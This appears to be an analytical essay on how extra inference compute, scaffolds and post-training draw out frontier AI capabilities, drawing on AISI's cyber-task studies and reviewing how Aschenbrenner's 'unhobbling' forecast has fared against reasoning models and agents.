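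AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular from March 2026, found that recent models could productively use token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allowed. About 8 percent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An attempt at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Each doubling of the budget raised scores by roughly the same number of points, so although the first few doublings are cheap, further gains become steadily more expensive.

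AISI describes a hypothetical model that succeeds at a task 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent of the time with 50 million. Under Anthropic's 2023 rule, the model would fail the task on the smaller budget and pass it on the larger one. A buffer of that size would not make up for such a small test budget.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, extended the work to other subjects. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI the same simple scaffold and budgets of 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt, 10 to 1,000 times the usual limits. When its working memory filled up, a model wrote a summary and carried on. It could also submit up to 999 answers to a problem. In one version of the experiment, the system told the model whether each answer was right, and in the other it confirmed only that the answer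 had been saved.

According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this research, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25 percent. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. AISI concludes that extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program. AISI also reports that newer models gain more from large budgets than older ones. Raising one recent model's budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of cybersecurity tasks it could reliably complete from about 40 minutes to about four hours, measured by how long they take a skilled person.

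*Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (Tu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) also shows the value of feedback. Eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, attempted the same problem up to 20 times and could see all their earlier attempts. Average scores were 5.6 percent higher than without feedback when the models also criticised their own answers, and 11.1 percent higher when they were told whether their answers were correct or their code passed public tests. Tu and colleagues treat the second figure as an upper bound, because real users often can't tell which answers are right. Most of the gains came in the early rounds.

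Tu and colleagues also found that stronger models improved more. This depends on their measure, which is the share of a model's errors that it managed to remove:

improvement = (best score − initial score) / (1 − initial score)

A model that rises from 80 to 90 percent removes half its errors and scores 0.5, while one that rises from 40 to 60 percent removes a third and scores 0.33, despite gaining twice as many points. The finding is still relevant to safety because the last errors are often the hardest to remove, but it does not mean that stronger models gained more points.

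### Has the hidden part grown since GPT-4?

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, and the elicitation gap is the ability that a test misses. This gap has arguably stayed level or shrunk since GPT-4. Developers now use large-scale reinforcement learning to train models for coding and other agent work, which brings out much of the ability before release that users once had to draw out with prompts and scaffolds. On tasks like these, a tester with an ordinary scaffold should see most of what the model can do.

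If the gap were very large, people should also be able to bring an old model close to the level of a new one. AISI tested seven models on two simulated networks and found that using ten times as many tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent, with no special skill needed from the operator. But with the budget fixed at 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed in a 32-step exercise rose from 1.7 with an August 2024 version of GPT-4o to 9.8 with Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Even a 59 percent improvement would have taken GPT-4o to fewer than three steps.

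The opposing view is that companies move on to the next model before they have fully explored the current one. People discovered much of what GPT-3 could do only after OpenAI released it, through a long period of experiment. Intensive training on code is also weak evidence about tasks that models are trained on less, such as running a small business or working through a graphical interface. Agents often fail at these in ways that better tools and more training might fix. Tests also cannot cover techniques that nobody has invented, so the absence of known large gains is limited reassurance.

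AISI says in the appendix to its trends report that it may underestimate the ceiling of models' abilities, because it often cannot fine-tune them, does not use as much inference compute as possible and does not always build special scaffolds. AISI is a government institute with early access to leading models, so most other testers face worse limits.

The two views are easier to reconcile if we consider scaffolds and inference separately. The evidence for a shrinking gap comes mainly from scaffolds on coding tasks, where developers have absorbed many of the old techniques into training, while the evidence for a growing gap comes mainly from inference, where newer models make better use of larger budgets than most tests provide. The inference problem is easier to fix, because a tester can raise the budget until the score stops rising, or report that it was still rising when the money ran out.

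### Gains that no developer can fully test

Goemans and colleagues use the term "non-model gains" for improvements that don't come from pre-training or standard post-training. An "inference gain" comes from using more computation per answer, a "systems gain" from scaffolds, tools or fine-tuning for a narrow purpose, and an "asset gain" from combining a model with something its developer doesn't have, such as classified data or specialised hardware.

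Each kind creates a different problem for testing. Inference gain can make smaller models competitive with larger ones. In one cited example, a model with 4 billion parameters matched OpenAI's o3-mini, a larger reasoning model, by repeatedly combining its own draft answers. If the small model's weights are public, its developer cannot restrict who does this. A good scaffold is also hard to contain, because the method spreads freely once people know it. Asset gain is the hardest to estimate, because developers cannot test a model with secret data they have never seen. However, only the few organisations that hold such data can benefit.

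Under their proposed testing standard, a developer would estimate what a person or group with given resources could get out of the model in a given time, which is more practical than searching for the absolute limit of its abilities. The developer would also keep testing after release, watch public leaderboards and code repositories for new techniques, and work with national security authorities on tests that need restricted information. Forecasts could help with inference, where scores often rise predictably with compute, but improvements from scaffolds are harder to extrapolate.

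The main objection is that the base model still determines what any scaffold or budget can achieve. Most of the impressive demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. One was Big Sleep, a Google system that used a code browser and a debugger to find a previously unknown software flaw. Goemans and colleagues accept that most systems built on leading models don't advance the frontier. On this view, testing and protecting the best models remains the most effective policy.

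They reply that as cheaper and more accessible models improve, more people can reach a dangerous level of ability, even if the best models still set the upper limit. They want other safeguards to supplement model testing, not replace it. Their claim about wider access is weaker than the claim that outsiders can push a leading model far beyond its tested ability, but the evidence supports it better. It also shows a limit of safety buffers, because a developer can set a cautious threshold for its next model but not for one whose weights are already public. Cheap improvements to public models are also the hardest to reverse.

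## "Unhobbling" as a forecast, and how it has fared

### Five orders of magnitude, plus a driver without a number

Davidson and colleagues noted in 2023 that people who forecast AI progress had paid little attention to post-training enhancements. Aschenbrenner included them in his forecast. He thinks models went from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student in the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4. He estimates how much effective compute that improvement took, and asks whether the years to the end of 2027 will bring as much again.

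| Driver | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5 to 4 OOMs | 2 to 3 OOMs |
| Better algorithms | 1 to 2 OOMs | 1 to 3 OOMs, best guess 2 |
| Total effective compute | 4.5 to 6 OOMs | 3 to 6 OOMs, best guess 5 |
| Unhobbling | from base model to chatbot | from chatbot to agent |

The first two drivers each grow by about half an order of magnitude a year, which adds up to four orders of magnitude in four years. His best guess is five. Reaching that figure requires either assuming the larger of the computer clusters he considers or counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, which makes the period nearly five years.

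Aschenbrenner calls unhobbling the hardest driver to quantify and leaves it off his main chart of effective compute, although he judges its gains to be roughly as large as those from the other drivers. His conclusion depends heavily on it, because he expects five more orders of magnitude of effective compute alone to produce a very clever chatbot. He expects unhobbling to turn that chatbot into something that can plan, use tools and work alone for weeks.

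### The evidence he gives

Aschenbrenner's list of past unhobblings begins with training on human preferences, which made raw base models usable. He adds chain-of-thought prompting, which he equates to a more than tenfold increase in effective compute on mathematics and reasoning, and the LATS result, in which GPT-3.5 with an agent scaffold outscored plain GPT-4. Both examples are weaker than he suggests. Chain of thought is probably equivalent to something closer to a twofold increase on an average question, and plain GPT-4 scored higher when Kapoor and colleagues reran the LATS comparison.

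His other examples are stronger. OpenAI's post-release updates to GPT-4 raised its score from about 50 to 72 percent on MATH and from about 40 to 50 percent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Context windows, the amount of text a model can take in at once, grew from about 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 to more than a million in Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Given a dictionary and grammar materials for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, Gemini learned to translate English into it about as well as a person using the same materials. But developers made these improvements, and a user can't normally add a longer context window to a finished model.

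For the overall size of the gains, Aschenbrenner cites the 5- to 30-fold range on Epoch's website and METR's tests of GPT-4. The success rate in METR's tests rose from 5 percent for the base model to 20 percent for the first public release, and to nearly 40 percent with later post-training, tools and scaffolds. METR interpreted this result more cautiously, writing that it tentatively appeared hard to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer had trained it competently for agent work.

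### From chatbot to remote worker

Aschenbrenner expects three further changes to produce a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that a company could take on much like a new employee.

One is onboarding. He compares GPT-4 to a clever new hire five minutes after arriving, who hasn't read the company's documents or seen its code. A very long context window might let a company supply all of this at once. Another is computer use, which would let the model join video calls, send email and work in ordinary software. The third is longer thinking, the only one for which he offers a calculation. He assumes that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute and works 40 hours a week, which comes to 240,000 tokens a week.

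| Tokens the model can use well | Equivalent human working time | Increase in inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | A few minutes | none (ChatGPT in 2024) |
| Thousands | Half an hour | 10 times |
| Tens of thousands | Half a workday | 100 times |
| Hundreds of thousands | A workweek | 1,000 times |
| Millions | Several months | 10,000 times |

He thinks the base model for such a worker might not need to be much better than GPT-4. He also expects the economic effect to be sudden. To use half-capable agents, companies would have to rebuild their procedures, and that could take longer than developing a full remote worker that needs little adaptation. Many might never get full use out of the intermediate models, so AI's economic value could jump even if its abilities rose smoothly.

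### Trading thinking time for training

To estimate what longer thinking would be worth, Aschenbrenner turns to Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a grid. A 2021 study by Jones found that a Hex program with 1.2 orders of magnitude more inference compute played as well as one with a single order more training compute. If the same rate held for language models, four orders of inference would replace

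4 / 1.2 ≈ 3.3 orders of training.

Thinking 10,000 times as long would help as much as roughly 2,000 times the pre-training. Aschenbrenner rounds this down to three orders of magnitude, which he compares to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

The rate may not be far off. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written a series of analyses of AI scaling, uses a slightly worse one for language models, 1,000 times the inference for 100 times the training. At that rate, four orders of magnitude more inference would still replace about 2.7 orders of magnitude of training. Applying a rate from a game to open-ended work is more doubtful. A Hex program can explore future moves exactly and always determine who won, but a language model often has no such check. AISI's experiments fit this worry, since larger budgets helped far more with software than with medical conversations.

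The model also has to use the extra tokens well. In 2024, models tended to lose track of the task or get stuck after a while. Aschenbrenner thought a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach them to plan and catch their own mistakes. But he wrote in a footnote that this would require "a new kind of training", because the internet contains very few records of a person's complete reasoning over a month-long project. Even later agents do not automatically use all the resources they are given. *Knowing is not enough; we must apply* reports experiments in which agents with a larger budget of data labels used more labels in total but a smaller share of the budget.

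The conversion of tokens into human working time has greatly overestimated what models can do. At 100 tokens a minute, 50 million tokens would be about four years of full-time work. When AISI gave a recent model that budget, it could reliably complete cybersecurity tasks that take a skilled person only about four hours. That is about 2,000 times less than the conversion implies, though the comparison is rough because such budgets can include text that the model rereads at every step.

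### Caveats and objections in 2024

Aschenbrenner names several ways he could be wrong. Developers might run out of good training text before they find a substitute, or the long trends might break. Unhobbling might stop at "expert chatbots" that never become co-workers. He describes his error bars as large. He uses Devin, an early coding agent, as an illustration, but admits he doesn't know how well it works in practice. He says his forecast could also be too slow, because a simple method for longer thinking could bring artificial general intelligence before 2027.

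Critics soon objected that Aschenbrenner counts orders of magnitude in chips, in algorithms and in the resulting abilities, so readers cannot always tell what has grown tenfold. His defenders answered that every driver is measured in the same unit, the training compute that would have produced the same improvement. This works well for an algorithm that reduces the compute needed for all pre-training, but poorly for unhobbling, because the equivalent compute changes from one benchmark to the next and some gains have no equivalent. The objection has little effect on the figure of five orders of magnitude, which excludes unhobbling, but it means that the step from chatbot to remote worker rests on Aschenbrenner's judgement rather than a measured trend.

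Eli and Joel tried to draw a trend from the 2023 survey, but they called it very rough because the data were too thin. They wanted to use it to assess the risks of models with public or stolen weights, which outsiders can keep improving for years. They also called for testing dangerous abilities directly rather than relying on gains averaged over ordinary tasks.

Another complaint was that calling a model "hobbled" can excuse any failure. If GPT-4 cannot do something that a high-school student can, a proponent can always reply that the model has the ability but something is blocking it. That reply is reasonable only when someone can identify the obstacle, remove it and show the improvement, as Wei and colleagues did with the apple problem.

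Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argued that unhobbling could not make up for a lack of reasoning. A model with a web browser still has to judge which pages to trust, and chain of thought helps only if the model picks the right intermediate questions and answers them correctly. The paper's flat claim that language models cannot reason is outdated now that reasoning models exist, but its point about reliability has held up better. An AI researcher that invents even a small share of its results, and then builds on them, soon produces nothing of value. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and never corrects itself, it completes 100 steps without an error only 37 percent of the time. Long projects therefore depend on error correction, which Aschenbrenner expected models to learn with a little training.

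In mid-2024 that expectation looked optimistic. Context windows were already long but had helped some programmers less than expected. The plan to keep a model on track for millions of tokens seemed to restate the problem rather than solve it. At least one critic who argued this way conceded the point in December 2024, after OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1.

### What reasoning models were worth

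OpenAI released o1 three months after the essay. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a blog post that scores his predictions, counts his prediction of longer thinking as a success because he described a kind of model that did not yet exist. He had worked at OpenAI until the spring before the essay came out, so he may have been better informed than most outsiders.

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated the compute-equivalent gain from this change. Using data on OpenAI's GPT models, it fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts benchmark scores from training compute. For each reasoning model, it used the curve to find how much pre-training compute would give the same score, then divided that by the compute of the model's probable base model. For o1 and GPT-4o on the hardest GPQA questions, the result was about 9. Across three science and mathematics benchmarks and two companies' models, the estimates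 ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of around 10. At Aschenbrenner's rate, training compute takes two years to grow tenfold.

The estimate has several weaknesses. Epoch AI had to guess which models formed a pair, and o3 may be based on GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o. The curve ignores improvements in pre-training methods, so the true gain could be larger. A very large gain can also correspond to a training run that nobody could carry out, because there isn't enough text.

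The gains were broader than those from most earlier enhancements. Scores showed essentially no improvement on only about 10 percent of the benchmarks where Epoch AI could compare reasoning models with ordinary ones, and they rose by more than 5 percentage points on most of the others. But benchmarks consist mostly of questions whose answers are easy to check, and reasoning models do best on those. They did little better than ordinary models at writing fiction or working out where a photograph was taken.

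### Paying at every use

Epoch AI estimated that these early reasoning models took less than 20 percent extra compute to train. But they wrote far more before answering, so each use took more compute.

Epoch AI tried to separate the two effects by comparing Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with or without extended thinking, with its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It attributed about half the gain to the training and half to the longer thinking. Ord objected that even without extended thinking, the newer model's answers were about twice as long, so the half attributed to training included some extra inference. He plotted the newer model's score against the tokens it used, extended the trend to the length of the older model's answers, and counted only the difference at equal length as the effect of training.

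| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA, hardest set | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Practice problems for AIME, a mathematics competition | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The longest chains of thought were 30 times as long as the older model's answers, and so about 30 times as expensive. Ord's split understates the role of training in one respect, because training taught the model to use such long chains.

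The cost of long answers falls over time, so a capability that is expensive to use at first may not stay expensive for long. Aschenbrenner estimates that the cost of scoring about 50 percent on MATH fell nearly a thousandfold in less than two years.

Reinforcement learning, meanwhile, has come to use a lot of compute itself. Ord compared the slopes in OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3, and estimated that raising an AIME score from 20 to 80 percent took about 100 times more compute for inference, but would take about 10,000 times more for reinforcement learning. Such increases were practical while developers started from almost nothing. If reinforcement learning uses 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase raises the total by only about 9 percent. Once it uses as much as pre-training, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. A chart that xAI showed at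 the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company was already using as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training.

Ord concludes that cheap growth in reinforcement learning is nearly over and that progress will be slower than many expect. He read his slopes off company charts that partly lack numbers on their axes and mostly cover a single exam, and better training methods could change the slopes. His point about cost holds even if the slopes are wrong, because no developer can keep multiplying a large expense by ten.

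Reasoning models are therefore good evidence for unhobbling as Aschenbrenner described it. A base model much like GPT-4o did far better once its developer trained it to think for longer, and the first round of that training was cheap. But reasoning models are much weaker evidence for improvement "without expensive retraining", because only a well-funded developer could have paid for the later rounds.

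### Drawing out ability or adding it

The word "unhobbling" implies that the model had the ability all along. In Aschenbrenner's account of longer thinking, the model already has most of the raw capability and needs only a few extra skills. Elsewhere in the essay, he treats similar training as a source of new ability. His example is AlphaGo, which first learned Go by imitating human experts and then played millions of games against itself until it found moves that hardly any human would have played. He hopes that an equivalent for language models will make up for the shortage of training text.

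Small amounts of data can change a model's behaviour a great deal, which suggests that post-training mainly draws on what the model learned in pre-training. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* takes this view but rejects the idea that the change is superficial. It points out that reinforcement learning on mathematics problems alone can teach a base model to write out a full chain of thought.

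One way to test whether training added an ability or made an existing one reliable is to let the base model try a problem many times. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts and the trained model succeeds nearly always, the training made an existing ability reliable. If the base model never succeeds, the training probably added something, although no number of failures can prove the ability was absent. A user who gets one attempt can't tell the two cases apart. The difference matters for safety because an outsider might bring out an existing ability with a scaffold or a few hundred examples, while an ability that comes from months of reinforcement learning is much harder to reproduce.

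### Agents and the 2027 date

Agents have improved greatly since the essay, mainly because the models inside them are better. Aschenbrenner reported that GPT-4 alone solved about 2 percent of the software problems in SWE-bench, and that Devin's scaffold raised this to between 14 and 23 percent. Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 have since scored above 70 percent on a later version of the test, with little difference between scaffolds. Aschenbrenner also expected models to solve GPQA within a generation or two. The best score was about 60 percent when he wrote, and according to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had reached 94.3 percent by May 2026. All three of his drivers contributed to these results, so the results support his overall forecast more than they support unhobbling in particular.

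The other two steps are harder to judge. OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent, a 2025 system that operates a web browser, completed 87 percent of the tasks on one benchmark of website use but 58 percent on another. Long context windows were supposed to provide onboarding, but a model that reads a company's documents again for each job does not learn from experience as an employee does. Some critics think this is the main thing missing. They argue that a person can notice a gap in their knowledge and plan how to fill it, and that better prompts and scaffolds will not give a model that ability.

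Disagreement about full automation is now mostly about work that is hard to check. Epoch AI expected reasoning training to keep improving models for at least another year, mostly in mathematics and programming. It expected the gains to spread to other work but was unsure how quickly. Ord expects the rising cost of both training and inference to delay general automation. Aschenbrenner argues that AI doesn't need to master every job first, because systems that could automate AI research would remove the remaining obstacles themselves. He expects models to be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by the end of 2027, which is still a year away.
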